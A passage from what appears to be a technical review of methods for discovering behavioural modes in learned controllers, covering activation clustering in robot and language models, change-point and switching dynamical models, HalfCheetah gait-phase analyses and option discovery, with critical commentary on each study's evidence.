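For example, there might be four segments, three close together and one far away. If ε is tiny, each segment has only itself as a neighbour, and if ε is huge, each has all four. In both cases every p is 1/4 and H is 2 bits. At a size in between, the neighbour counts are 3, 3, 3 and 1, and H falls to about 1.90 bits. The rule therefore finds the scale at which the neighbour counts are most uneven. It does not test whether there are any clusters, since H also has a minimum when the data have only slight, accidental unevenness.

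The other setting, the number of neighbours a core segment must exceed, was the average number at that ε, rounded up. Segments in sparser parts of the data could therefore not be core segments, and many came out as noise. Remman and Lekkas then moved each noise segment into the cluster whose nearest few segments were closest to it on average, and repeated this until the clusters stopped changing.

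As a result, the final partition labels every stretch of every rollout, including many in which the algorithm found no pattern. An operator could not tell from the labels which stretches were typical of their cluster and which had been forced into it. *REFACTOR-VLA* (2026), a study that looks for reusable movements in a robot model, handles this better. When it replaced k-means with HDBSCAN as a check, it kept the noise as a separate class and included it in the score.

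The rollouts were the same, so the increase from 17 clusters without the embedding to 42 with it comes entirely from the analysis. The embedding cannot have added information. Because no memory or randomness is involved, the car's position and velocity determine all 64 activations, so the points lie on a curved two-dimensional surface in the 64-dimensional activation space. Any clustering of the points divides that surface, and TRACLUS divided it more finely after PaCMAP had reshaped it.

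It is hard to say which part of the embedding was responsible, because Remman and Lekkas compared only two versions of the data, and PaCMAP both lowered the number of dimensions and rearranged the distances. Clustering the 13 principal components directly would have separated the two effects, since those components keep the original distances almost intact. A count near 17 would have suggested that the rearrangement was responsible.

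They argue for the finer partition on the grounds that the coarse clusters mixed behaviours. One of the 17 included stretches where the car accelerated right while moving right, left while moving right, and left while moving left. That does seem like too much for one "tactic", but splitting a cluster until all its actions are the same can divide a single rule, as it would with the cart. It is more persuasive that many boundaries from the coarse partition also appear in the fine one, despite a large change of method. Those boundaries are therefore the better candidates for real changes in the policy.

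Remman and Lekkas also used the clusters to look for mistakes. They examined episodes in which the car started with close to the minimum energy needed to reach the goal without rolling back first. In one, the car began in a cluster that they interpreted as driving for the goal, but then rolled left. Forcing the first action to be full acceleration to the left raised the return (the total reward for the episode) from 17 to 22. In another, the policy was slow to settle on a direction before the car climbed. Forcing the first three actions to be full acceleration to the right raised the return from 37 to 41. Each time step subtracts one point from the return, so the changes saved five and four steps respectively.

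Each gain is from one episode of one policy. The researchers chose the new actions using their knowledge of the problem, not the clusters, and they acknowledge that in a task this simple they could have used the same knowledge to find the mistakes without clustering. The gains also do not show that the clusters are modes, since a policy with a single rule can make poor choices too.

### Strategies in a language model

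Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, applied a similar procedure to language models solving mathematics problems. Each rollout is a written solution, and the candidate modes are problem-solving strategies. The researchers also checked whether the clusters correspond to behaviours that the model can be made to produce, which most work on controllers does not do.

Cui and colleagues worked with three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They collected several solutions to each problem and fed each one back through the model with the original question. They averaged the hidden states over the early part of the solution and over the middle part, then joined the two averages into one vector. They used a Dirichlet process mixture to divide the vectors into fine clusters. They then read typical correct solutions from the stable clusters and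 merged clusters whose solutions used the same method, which left seven candidate strategies.

Merging by meaning makes the result readable, but it also makes the result depend on the reader's own categories. Someone else might have chosen different boundaries, especially between "equation setup" and "formula application", two of the strategies the researchers kept. And because they read only correct solutions, they could easily have missed a way of reasoning that usually fails.

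They then tested the candidates on a separate set of problems. For each strategy, they prompted the model with example solutions, a short instruction, or a placebo instruction of similar length and form that named no method. They kept a strategy only if both the examples and the instruction moved more solutions into its clusters than the plain question or the placebo did. Five of the seven passed. The instructions produced 88% of the shift that full examples did, and the placebos had almost no effect. The two groups that failed had looked coherent to a reader, which is a good reason to be wary of untested clusters.

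To define a strategy's territory more tightly, they computed a ratio for each fine cluster k,

lift = P(k | instruction) / P(k | plain question),

and kept the clusters with the highest lift until these covered half of the solutions that the instruction sent to that strategy. A lift of 3, for example, means that the instruction makes solutions in that cluster three times as common.

This still doesn't show that the strategies are different ways of reasoning, because an instruction to define variables and write equations will change the wording of a solution, and hidden states reflect wording. The answers are more informative. On problems where every first attempt had failed, the model solved more by switching to the best alternative strategy than by making further attempts with its usual strategy. However, the researchers picked the best alternative in hindsight, from the same kind of results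 used to judge it, which inflates the benefit.

Cui and colleagues avoid the problem in a later comparison. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model further with the help of the five strategies, then tested it, without any instruction, on new problems that the original model had failed 16 times in a row. It solved 26% of them, compared with 19% after training with five generic instructions, such as to plan first or to look for an analogy, and 17% after ordinary training. The discovered clusters therefore seem to have helped by more than just adding variety.

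A single vector represents each solution, so it doesn't show whether the strategy changed partway through. This is acceptable when choosing how to begin a problem, but a supervisor needs to know when a controller changes mode.

### Robot foundation models

The largest learned controllers are now vision-language-action models, which take camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and output movements. Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) clustered the activations of one of them, NVIDIA's 3-billion-parameter GR00T N1.5, in *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*. GR00T's vision-language part processes the images and the instruction. Its action decoder then refines random numbers into a movement in four passes.

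They ran the model on 24,000 recorded moments from 24 tabletop tasks, averaged the activations within each layer, and merged the closest groups up to a distance threshold tuned for that layer. This gave an average of about 15,700 clusters on the unreduced activations, or roughly one for every 1.5 moments. The average was 26 after PCA reduced each vector to 100 dimensions.

Compression therefore cut the number of clusters about 600-fold here, but more than doubled it in Mountain Car. The two results don't conflict, because the compression and clustering methods both differed. Together they show that the number of clusters in a set of activations can rise or fall greatly even when the controller stays the same.

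Wulff and colleagues also clustered the output of the vision-language part, weighting each piece by the action decoder's attention to it. With PCA, this gave about 7 clusters and the best separation of any version, but the silhouette score was only 0.16, where 1 means well-separated clusters and 0 means that points typically lie on the border between two. Part of the improvement comes from clustering different data, because the weighted version replaces the decoder's noisy early activations with a cleaner signal from elsewhere in the model.

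The largest clusters differed in how far into the task the recorded moments occurred and in the position of the robot's arms. Another AI model's descriptions of the clusters were much alike, mostly about picking things up and putting them in a container. The clusters look like regions of state space and phases of one activity. The recorded moments came from an existing dataset and not from GR00T's own rollouts, so they don't show what happens after GR00T makes a mistake, which is what a supervisor would most want to know.

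*SAFE* (2025) used the models' own rollouts, both successful and failed. Its t-SNE map of a robot model called π₀-FAST places failed runs from different tasks together in a "failure zone". In one example, the activations move into this zone after the robot drops a pot. But a failure detector using PCA and k-means on the same model scored only 57 on tasks it had not seen, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A method that used distances to the nearest recorded activations scored 85. The activations evidently contain information about failure, but the k-means clusters captured little of it, even though the failure zone looks clear on the map.

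Some researchers cluster a network's units instead of time steps. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) grouped units by the words associated with them. Forcing the "fast" group on made a simulated arm move about 28% further on average than forcing the "slow" group on. An operator can adjust such a group, but it is not a mode, because the same units can be active to different degrees throughout a task.

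The best evidence about what such activations contain comes from a study that did not look for modes. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded the activations of the model π₀.₅ during one task, then copied them into the model while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. In simulation, its actions were closer to those of the recorded task 99.6% of the time, excluding near-ties. When they repeated the experiment with a physical arm, they moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials the arm went to the object's old position, even if that meant closing its gripper on nothing.

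In π₀.₅, then, the copied activations specify a movement to a particular place. Clustering them would probably separate reaches to the left side of the table from reaches to the right much more readily than it would separate reaching from grasping, even though the same rule might govern both reaches. The effect was much weaker in other models, at 57% for GR00T N1.5 and 52% for the smaller SmolVLA, so clusters in those models may correspond to something else.

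Grant and colleagues also tested the averaging that often comes before clustering. π₀.₅ plans 50 steps of movement at a time and has a separate set of activations for each. The researchers averaged these sets, passed the average through a network trained to reconstruct it, and put the result back into the model. The model's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the reconstruction was accurate by the usual numerical measure. The average had lost the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task, so clustering averaged activations from π₀.₅ would miss these changes of behaviour. Averaging did no harm in their main comparison for GR00T, where the success rate was 80% with the steps kept separate and 83% with them averaged. This gives some reassurance about the clusters that Wulff and colleagues found.

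## Dividing behaviour into segments over time

Clustering single time steps ignores their order. Shuffling the steps of a recording before running k-means would give the same clusters, apart from the effect of the clustering seed. For example, a recording with six steps from cluster A and six from cluster B could have the sequence AAAAAABBBBBB, which might be a controller changing mode once, or ABABABABABAB, which looks like a two-stage cycle. The clusters are identical in both cases. Ignoring order can also merge steps that belong in different clusters. A swinging leg passes through the vertical on its way forward and again on its way back, and if the data contain only joint angles, both moments will be put in the same cluster.

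Grouping consecutive time steps into windows preserves a little of their temporal order, as does the k-means variant that Zahavy and colleagues used on Atari games. Segmentation methods go further by estimating both when the behaviour changes and what it changes to.

### Change points and hidden Markov models

Change-point detection cuts a recording into segments. It picks the cuts that minimise

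Σₘ C(m) + βM,

where C(m) measures how badly a simple description fits segment m, M is the number of cuts, and β is a penalty for each cut. The simplest description is a constant, in which case C(m) is the sum of squared differences from the segment's average. If an action is 0 for 100 steps and then 1 for 100 steps, a single average of 0.5 leaves a total error of 200 × 0.25 = 50. One cut at the change removes all of it, so the algorithm makes that cut whenever β is below 50.

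The changes an algorithm can find depend on how it describes each segment. For the cart with the centring force a = −kx, an algorithm that fits a constant force to each segment will tend to cut the recording whenever the cart crosses the centre. If it fits a value of k to each segment instead, the only worthwhile cut is where k drops to a tenth.

Gradual change can produce false segments. If the action rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 200 steps, a cut in the middle lowers the error from about 16.7 to about 4.2. With β below 12.5, the algorithm will find at least two segments even though the controller never switched modes. The algorithm also doesn't identify when a mode recurs, so the analyst still has to cluster the segments to find which ones belong to the same mode.

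A hidden Markov model finds the segments and matches them up together. It gives each time step t an unobserved label zₜ, a number from 1 to K. ("Hidden" refers to the label here and has nothing to do with a network's hidden state.) The model has two parts:

P(zₜ₊₁ = j | zₜ = i) = πᵢⱼ

yₜ ~ p(y | zₜ)

Here πᵢⱼ is the probability that label j follows label i, yₜ is the recorded data at step t, and p(y | zₜ) is the distribution of the data under label zₜ. Fitting typically alternates between estimating the labels from the current parameters and updating the parameters from those labels.

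The transition probabilities keep the labels from switching back and forth too quickly. Suppose there are two labels and each has a 99% chance of continuing at every step. Switching to the other label for a single odd reading and then back replaces two continuations with two switches, which makes the sequence of labels (0.01/0.99)², or about 1/9,800, times as probable. The reading would have to fit the other label about 9,800 times better to justify the change.

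The model assumes that the chance of leaving a label is the same however long the label has lasted, so the average dwell time is 1/(1 − πᵢᵢ) steps but the most likely dwell time is always one step. A mode that lasts 200 steps on average would end within 10 steps about 5% of the time. Few engineered modes behave this way. For example, an autopilot's climb lasts about as long as it takes to reach the new altitude. *Bayesian Inference in Recurrent Explicit Duration Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) adds duration variables to a related model to segment recordings more accurately.

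A plain hidden Markov model also handles steady movement badly. Each label has a fixed distribution of data, so the model may split a lander's smooth descent into several labels, one for each band of altitude. An autoregressive version instead gives each label a linear rule for predicting the next reading from the current one, so a single label can cover the whole descent.

Much of this machinery has been developed further by people who study animals, which come without mode labels too.

 

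MoSeq fits an autoregressive hidden Markov model to depth-camera recordings of mice and divides their movement into "syllables". These typically last less than a second, which makes them closer to phases than to modes. VAME trains a recurrent autoencoder on an animal's posture over time and groups the codes into recurring motifs. According to *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), both kinds of tool have a drawback, because clustering methods lack a model of how behaviour unfolds and traditional dynamics models make strong assumptions about it.

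### Switching between linear rules

A switching linear dynamical system extends the autoregressive model to data that are noisy or have many dimensions. In *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016) write it as three equations:

zₜ₊₁ ~ π(zₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + b + vₜ

yₜ = C xₜ + d + wₜ

The first equation works as in the hidden Markov model, and π(zₜ) lists the transition probabilities from the current label. In the second, xₜ is a short list of numbers that summarises the state of the system, which the analyst has to infer. The matrix A determines how x changes from one step to the next, b adds a constant, and vₜ is random noise. Each label has its own A and b, and the equation uses those of the new label, zₜ₊₁. In the third equation, C and d convert x into the recorded data yₜ, and wₜ is measurement noise. If the analyst can observe x directly, the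 model reduces to the autoregressive hidden Markov model.

When the data are the states of a controlled machine, A mixes the controller with the machine. Suppose the machine moves according to xₜ₊₁ = F xₜ + G aₜ and the controller applies aₜ = −K xₜ. Then

xₜ₊₁ = (F − GK) xₜ,

so A = F − GK. A new label could mean that the controller changed its rule, K, or that the road became icy and changed F or G. Doubling the cart's mass halves the acceleration that any given force produces, which looks exactly like halving k. To find modes of the controller itself, it is better to fit the switching rule to the actions, given the states: aₜ = −K xₜ + noise, with a separate K for each label.

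In the standard model, switches happen at random regardless of x. Linderman and colleagues' recurrent version makes the next label depend on x as well. It computes

νₜ₊₁ = R xₜ + r,

where R and r belong to the current label, and converts ν into probabilities for the next one. They tested it on 10,000 simulated steps of a point moving around an oval, like a racing car, under four linear rules. The recurrent model recovered the four rules and the regions where each applied. When they generated new paths from a standard model, the paths looked nothing like the oval, because the labels lasted for random lengths of time.

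R may be the most useful part of the model for a supervisor, since it describes the conditions under which one mode switches to another. It can also help distinguish two kinds of mode. If the next label depends only on x, the labels are regions of state space, but if it also depends on the current label, the same x can occur under different labels, as with Degani's cruise control on the exit ramp.

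But a switching model can fit a system well even if the system does not switch. Linderman and colleagues also fitted the recurrent model to the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos, and it approximated the motion well. The Lorenz system follows one smooth set of equations everywhere. Its path circles two lobes in turn, and a few linear pieces can approximate that path, just as straight lines can approximate a curve. A neural network policy is often a smooth function too, so a switching model could easily fit a controller that has no modes.

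Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, point out that the recurrent model may flip back and forth between labels when a path runs close to a border between pieces. These flips would look like rapid mode switching in a controller, although they come from the model. The paper's alternative blends neighbouring linear rules smoothly across borders of adjustable width, which seems to better describe a network whose response changes gradually.

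The same idea can describe the memory of a recurrent network. Near a fixed point h*, a hidden state that would stay put under constant input, the network's update is approximately linear:

hₜ − h* ≈ J (hₜ₋₁ − h*),

where the matrix J contains the slopes of the update at h*. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) train a recurrent network together with a switching model built from such approximations, and a second function learns to locate the fixed points. They validated it on two synthetic tasks. Because the network and the switching model learn together, the method suits someone who is building a controller better than someone who has to analyse a finished one.

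### Ten clusters in a running robot

Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, segmented the behaviour of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Its controller was a well-trained policy without memory that takes 17 numbers describing the robot's posture and velocities and outputs 6 joint torques. They recorded five runs of 1,000 steps each and compressed the 17 numbers to two with UMAP. They then grouped the points by Ward's method, an agglomerative algorithm that at each step makes the merge that least increases the variance within clusters.

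Nothing so far uses the order of the steps. Order comes in only when Yasui and colleagues choose the number of clusters, K. They tried every K from 2 to 20 and kept the one with the lowest transition entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the next step's cluster from the current one. For cluster i it is

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the share of transitions from cluster i that lead to cluster j. The overall score is the average of the Hᵢ, weighted by the number of steps in each cluster. The lowest score came at K = 10.

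Their table of transitions allows anyone to repeat the calculation. Of the 545 transitions from cluster 5, 276 led to cluster 0, 244 to cluster 6, 22 to cluster 1 and 1 to cluster 2, while 2 stayed in cluster 5. Taking these in the same order,

H₅ = 0.345 + 0.360 + 0.130 + 0.012 + 0.021 ≈ 0.87 nats.

From cluster 7, 250 of 251 transitions led to cluster 8, so H₇ is only about 0.03 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). An even choice between two clusters would give 0.69 nats.

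The same counts give the average dwell time in each cluster. A visit that lasts d steps contains d − 1 transitions from the cluster to itself, so the number of visits equals the number of steps minus the number of self-transitions. Cluster 0 has 764 steps and 137 self-transitions, so it has 627 visits, which last 1.22 steps on average.

| Cluster | Steps | Most common next cluster | Self-transitions | Entropy (nats) | Average dwell time (steps) |
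|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 764 | 1 | 137 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 622 | 2 | 5 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 645 | 3 | 20 | 0.26 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 621 | 4 | 3 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 615 | 5 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 546 | 0 | 2 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 260 | 7 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 251 | 8 | 0 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 324 | 9 | 24 | 0.28 | 1.08 |
| 9 | 352 | 0 | 53 | 0.71 | 1.18 |

The robot moves through the ten clusters in quite a regular order, with a weighted average entropy of about 0.42 nats, compared with 2.30 if it jumped among them at random. Yasui and colleagues identify a short cycle, 0→1→2→3→4→5→0, and a long one that continues from 5 through 6, 7, 8 and 9 before returning to 0. In the short cycle the robot flies with its legs spread, lands on its front leg, pulls in the rear leg, leans back and takes off again. In the long cycle it leans back further, lands on its rear leg or on both legs,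 and has to jump once more. Yasui and colleagues say the extra clusters occur when the robot fails to return directly from cluster 5 to cluster 0.

They identify cluster 5 as the branching point because every other cluster has one successor that accounts for more than 70% of its transitions. Entropy alone would not have shown this so clearly, since cluster 0 scores nearly as high, at 0.80 nats, even though it has one main successor and several less common ones.

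One step lasts 0.05 seconds by default, according to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* documentation. At that setting, even the longest average dwell time is about 0.06 seconds. The short cycle takes roughly 0.3 seconds and the long one roughly 0.5. The segments are phases of a gait, as Yasui and colleagues call them.

The short dwell times conflict with one of the study's stated aims. Yasui and colleagues say their clustering includes a temporal constraint that encourages consecutive states to share a cluster, but only 244 of the 4,995 transitions (4.9%) stay in the same cluster. Their wording elsewhere could mean that states in the same cluster should be followed by states that share a cluster with each other, which fits both the formula and the result much better.

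Transition entropy cannot distinguish phases from modes, because it is low whenever transitions are predictable, however long each state lasts. A perfectly regular cycle of one-step phases scores 0. Two modes that each have a 1% chance of ending at every step, and so last five seconds on average, score about 0.06.

In a follow-up, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026), Yasui and colleagues note that many self-transitions can lower the entropy trivially. They replace it with

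C = Σᵢ wᵢ (1 − pᵢᵢ) maxⱼ pᵢⱼ,

where wᵢ is the share of steps in cluster i and the maximum runs over the other clusters. The score is high when the robot leaves each cluster quickly and always for the same next one. They then choose the K at which C is high relative to the number of clusters. This makes sense for finding gait phases, but it works against anyone looking for modes, because the two five-second modes would score 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 out of a possible 1.

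The follow-up also clusters each state together with the action, the next state and the next action. Since the policy has no memory or randomness, the state already determines the action, and in this simulator the two together largely determine what comes next. The extra variables therefore add little information, but they change the distances, so two similar postures that lead to different movements are further apart. On HalfCheetah this raised C from 0.775 to 0.834, while changing only the criterion left it at 0.776, so most of the improvement there came from the distances.

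The number of clusters also varied. Yasui and colleagues repeated the original method on HalfCheetah with ten seeds and got 8.0 clusters on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. They don't specify what the seeds controlled, but they used one pre-trained policy per robot, so the variation probably comes from the rollouts or the embedding. For the two-legged Walker2D, the new method gave an average of 12.3 clusters with a standard deviation of 5.3. The ten clusters found in the first study may therefore not be a fixed property of the policy.

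The first study's recordings may still contain a longer-lasting mode. The robot chose the short and long cycles almost equally often, but the table counts only pairs of consecutive steps, so it can't show the order of those choices. The robot might have alternated between the cycles, picked one at random each time, or run smoothly for ten seconds and then stumbled for ten. A supervisor could follow the last pattern. An analyst could check for it by listing the branch the robot took at each visit to cluster 5 and looking for long runs of the same branch.

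### A simple model for each phase

Yasui and colleagues also tried to describe what the policy does in each phase. For each cluster, they fitted an Explainable Boosting Machine, which approximates each torque as a sum of separate curves:

a = Σᵢ fᵢ(sᵢ) + b,

where sᵢ is one of the 17 state variables, fᵢ is a curve learned for that variable, and b is a constant. Such a model is called a surrogate, because it stands in for the network and is easier to read. While the robot was in the air in phase 0, for instance, its height and vertical speed had a strong influence on the torques, which is sensible for a robot that is about to land.

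The surrogates' R² ranged from 0.61 in phase 1 to 0.90 in phase 5. Yasui and colleagues attribute the poor fit in phase 1 to the sudden forces when the front leg hits the ground, which smooth curves cannot follow. They report no score for a single surrogate fitted to all ten phases, so it is hard to tell how much dividing the behaviour into phases helped.

Even a clear improvement would not prove that each phase has its own rule. For example, if a controller computes a = −x³, a straight line fitted near x = 0.1 has a slope of about −0.03, and one fitted near x = 1 has a slope of about −3. The slopes differ a hundredfold, but the controller uses a single formula and never switches between rules. Any sufficiently curved policy will produce different linear surrogates in different regions.

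Phase 5 can lead to either phase 0 or phase 6. Yasui and colleagues fitted one surrogate to the states that led to phase 0 and another to those that led to phase 6. The robot's pitch velocity, the speed at which its body tips forward or back, contributed much more to the torques before phase 6 than before phase 0. They conclude that the policy switches between the two phases according to this momentum.

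This may be right, but they measured the average size of a variable's contribution, which depends on how much the variable varies as well as how strongly the policy responds to it. If the robot's pitch velocity varied more before phase 6, its contribution would grow without any change in the rule. A robot that is tipping backwards faster may also land on its rear leg for physical reasons. A direct test would be to change only the pitch velocity in phase 5 and see where the robot goes next.

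### Segments built from learned codes

A vector-quantised autoencoder takes recent history into account from the beginning. It consists of an encoder network, a list of code vectors called a codebook, and a decoder network. The encoder turns each step and its recent past into a vector zₜ, the model replaces zₜ with the nearest code in the codebook, and the decoder has to predict or reconstruct the data from the codes. A recording thus becomes a sequence of code numbers. The training loss is

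L = (prediction error) + α (‖zₜ − sg(c)‖² + ‖sg(zₜ) − c‖²),

where c is the nearest code, α is a weight, and sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first squared term pulls the encoder's output towards its code, and the second pulls the code towards the encoder's output.

Codes tend to be too fine to serve as modes, so researchers usually merge them afterwards. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) refines such a segmentation with a clustering step matched to the tasks. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, merge the codes by treating them as nodes in a graph. In the version of their study published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, they tested the method in four environments, and it outperformed methods that explain actions by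 whole trajectories on fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence. This is good evidence for using shorter segments, but it doesn't establish that these particular segments are the right ones.

An earlier version, from March 2025, gives the details for HalfCheetah. Rishav and colleagues trained the autoencoder on sequences of 50 states and actions, with 128 codes, and had it predict future states. They then linked every pair of codes i and j with a weight

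wᵢⱼ = (frequency of transitions from i to j) + λ ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖²,

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. Next they applied spectral clustering, which divides a network so that heavy links stay inside groups and the cuts fall on light ones. It does this by computing a few eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights, using them as coordinates for the codes, and running k-means on the result. The largest gap between successive eigenvalues determined the number of groups.

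Rishav and colleagues say the second term of their printed formula groups codes with similar representations, but the weight it adds grows with distance, so it favours grouping codes that are far apart. With their λ of 0.7, two codes at a squared distance of 0.1 gain 0.07 from this term, while two at a squared distance of 4 gain 2.8. No transition frequency could outweigh that difference, because the frequencies are normalised. A term that shrinks with distance, such as λ exp(−‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖²), would do what they describe. The printed term may well be a misprint, so anyone reusing the method should check which version the code computes.

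The tuning of λ is a more serious concern. Rishav and colleagues varied it until people could easily interpret the clusters, and settled on 0.7 for HalfCheetah, 0.6 for the Atari game Seaquest and 0.4 for a small grid world. They acknowledge that other values might also produce clusters with some recognisable behaviour. But because they chose λ to make the clusters interpretable, interpretability is not evidence that the clusters are real. It would be safer to tune λ on some of the recordings, then have people who have not seen those clusters describe the clusters from the remaining recordings.

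The method gave ten clusters for HalfCheetah, with labels including "jump prep using hind legs", "gait transition, braking" and "falling with recovery". Another cluster, "initial states of sequence", may be an artefact, because the encoder has no earlier steps to use at the start of each 50-step sequence. The descriptions are not always consistent. Cluster 1 is running on the hind legs in the list of clusters but on the front legs in a figure caption.

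Rishav and colleagues also trained a separate network to imitate the actions in each cluster. They explain a new action by attributing it to the cluster whose network predicts it most closely. These networks serve the same purpose as Yasui and colleagues' surrogates and have a similar weakness. One network's prediction is always closest, even if several are almost equally close or none is accurate, so an attribution should include the prediction error and the margin over the second-closest network.

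Both HalfCheetah analyses arrived at ten clusters, but this is not a replication.

| | Yasui and colleagues | Rishav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the recordings | One well-trained policy | Partly trained agents |
| Unit of clustering | The state at a single step | A code for a step and its recent past |
| Use of order | Only in choosing the number of clusters | In the codes and in the links between them |
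| Choice of number | Lowest transition entropy | Largest eigenvalue gap, after tuning λ by eye |
| Example of a cluster | Front leg touching the ground | Falling with recovery |

A regular gait has frequent transitions between successive phases, so Rishav and colleagues' first term tends to merge phases that Yasui and colleagues' method keeps separate. "Falling with recovery" sounds a little like the long cycle, in which the robot leans too far back and has to jump again, but partly trained agents presumably fall for many other reasons. Testing whether the methods agree would require running both on the same recordings and comparing the labels step by step with an agreement score.

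## Using options and skills as candidate modes

The two HalfCheetah analyses first divided the behaviour into clusters and then fitted a rule to each one. An option is a sub-policy that includes the rule from the start. Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery*, write it as

h = ⟨I_h, π_h, ψ_h⟩.

Option h can start in any state in its initiation set I_h. While the option runs, its policy π_h(a | s) picks the actions. After each step, the option ends with probability ψ_h(s), where s is the new state. When it ends, a high-level policy η picks the next option. Each part has a counterpart in an engineered mode, such as the autothrottle's HOLD mode on flight 214.

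| Part of the option | Counterpart in a mode | HOLD on flight 214 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation set, I_h | Entry condition | The pilot moves the thrust levers to idle |
| Policy, π_h | The rule linking inputs to actions | Add no power, however far the airspeed falls |
| Termination rule, ψ_h | Exit condition | Both flight directors are off at the same time |

The first row matches least closely. Moving the levers was enough to start HOLD, whereas an initiation set only limits where an option may start, and η determines which of the allowed options does. Villecroze and colleagues, like many others, let every option start in any state, and their η does not depend on the state. Such a model estimates how often each option starts but contains no entry conditions. An analyst would have to find those afterwards, for instance with decision trees like those Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted to their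 foraging agents.

The termination rule is more useful because an option's chance of ending can depend on the environment's state, which a plain hidden Markov model does not allow.

### Two tasks that share a name

Researchers use both "option discovery" and "skill discovery" for two different tasks. The first is finding options that would explain recordings of an existing controller. The second is training a new policy that acquires options or skills as it learns. Supervising a controller already in service requires the first, but much of the literature is about the second.

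In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) review methods for discovering options and skills. They group the methods by whether the structure comes from an agent's own experience, existing datasets, or foundation models such as large language models. The methods mainly aim to help an agent explore, learn from delayed rewards, and transfer what it has learned to new tasks. Klissarov and colleagues list interpretability as a further benefit, but note that not all the methods produce interpretable behaviour. They also consider it still unclear what makes a temporal structure good.

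By this standard, a set of options can be excellent even if no existing controller behaves according to them. A controller's good performance is also no evidence that it has anything like options inside. Klissarov and colleagues point out that single actions are always enough to represent the best possible policy.

### Recovering options from recordings

Kipf, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CompILE*, recover option-like segments from recorded states and actions. The analyst sets M, the maximum number of segments in a recording, and K, the number of available codes. The algorithm has to find the boundaries b₁, …, b_M, a code zᵢ for each segment, and a policy π(a | s, z) that depends on the code as well as the state. It looks for boundaries and codes that make

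Πᵢ p(bᵢ | bᵢ₋₁) p(zᵢ) Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, zᵢ)

large, where the inner product runs over the steps in segment i. All codes are equally probable beforehand, and p(bᵢ | bᵢ₋₁) is a Poisson distribution that favours segments about λ steps long.

Trying every combination would take too long, so a recurrent network estimates the boundaries and codes. It processes the recording and gives each step a probability of being the first boundary, then computes a code for the segment before that boundary. The algorithm masks out that segment and runs the same network on the remainder, for M passes in total.

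The boundaries stay soft during training, because gradient descent can adjust a probability gradually but cannot nudge a yes-or-no decision. Step t belongs to segment i with probability

P(t ∈ Cᵢ) = [1 − P(bᵢ ≤ t)] × Πⱼ P(bⱼ ≤ t),

where j runs over the earlier boundaries. For example, suppose the network gives a 70% chance that the second segment starts at step 11 and a 30% chance that it starts at step 12. Step 10 then belongs entirely to the first segment. Step 11 belongs 30% to the first and 70% to the second, assuming the second does not end that early. These shares weight the training loss:

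L = −Σᵢ Σₜ P(t ∈ Cᵢ) log π(aₜ | sₜ, zᵢ) + D.

The first term is small when each segment's code makes the recorded actions probable. D measures how much the probabilities of the guessed boundaries and codes differ from those assumed beforehand. After training, the algorithm uses hard boundaries.

Kipf and colleagues tested CompILE on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to touch three coloured balls in a given order. The recordings showed the arm and the balls but not which ball came next. CompILE recovered 62% of the boundaries exactly, compared with 25% for a method that cuts wherever an action is surprising. With five balls, its accuracy fell to 42%. When the researchers supplied the correct codes during training, accuracy with three balls rose to 99.5%, so most of the difficulty seems to be in finding what the segments have in common.

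The researchers got the 62% result by giving the algorithm the correct number of segments, M, and they report slightly worse results with other values. An analyst looking for unknown modes also has to guess λ, which matters if modes differ much in length. With λ = 100, the Poisson distribution makes a segment of 200 steps about 10¹⁷ times less probable than one of 100, which strongly favours cutting a long mode in two.

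The codes can also represent something unexpected. In a grid world where the agent had to fetch particular types of object, CompILE's codes mostly represented locations. Hu and colleagues had the same problem with their numbered balls.

### Options that shrink or swallow everything

A set of options can reproduce the recordings perfectly and still be useless, for example if every option lasts a single step and amounts to one action, or if a single option covers the whole recording. CompILE favours segments of a certain length, which is meant to prevent both extremes.

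Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, show how easily the first case arises. They recorded 2,000 demonstrations in which an agent fetched three objects in a grid world, and checked whether the learned boundaries fell between one object and the next. Two methods trained only to maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions learned one-step options. The methods found nearly all the true boundaries, but only 19% of the boundaries they placed were true. Cutting at every step would give about this share, because a true boundary comes about every five steps. Forcing the options to last at least three steps raised the share only to 26% or 27%, and the methods then missed almost half of the true boundaries.

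All these models reproduced the demonstrations well, so an analyst who had looked only at the quality of fit would have noticed nothing wrong.

Jiang and colleagues add a penalty for the information needed to list the options used in a recording,

code length = n × H(z),

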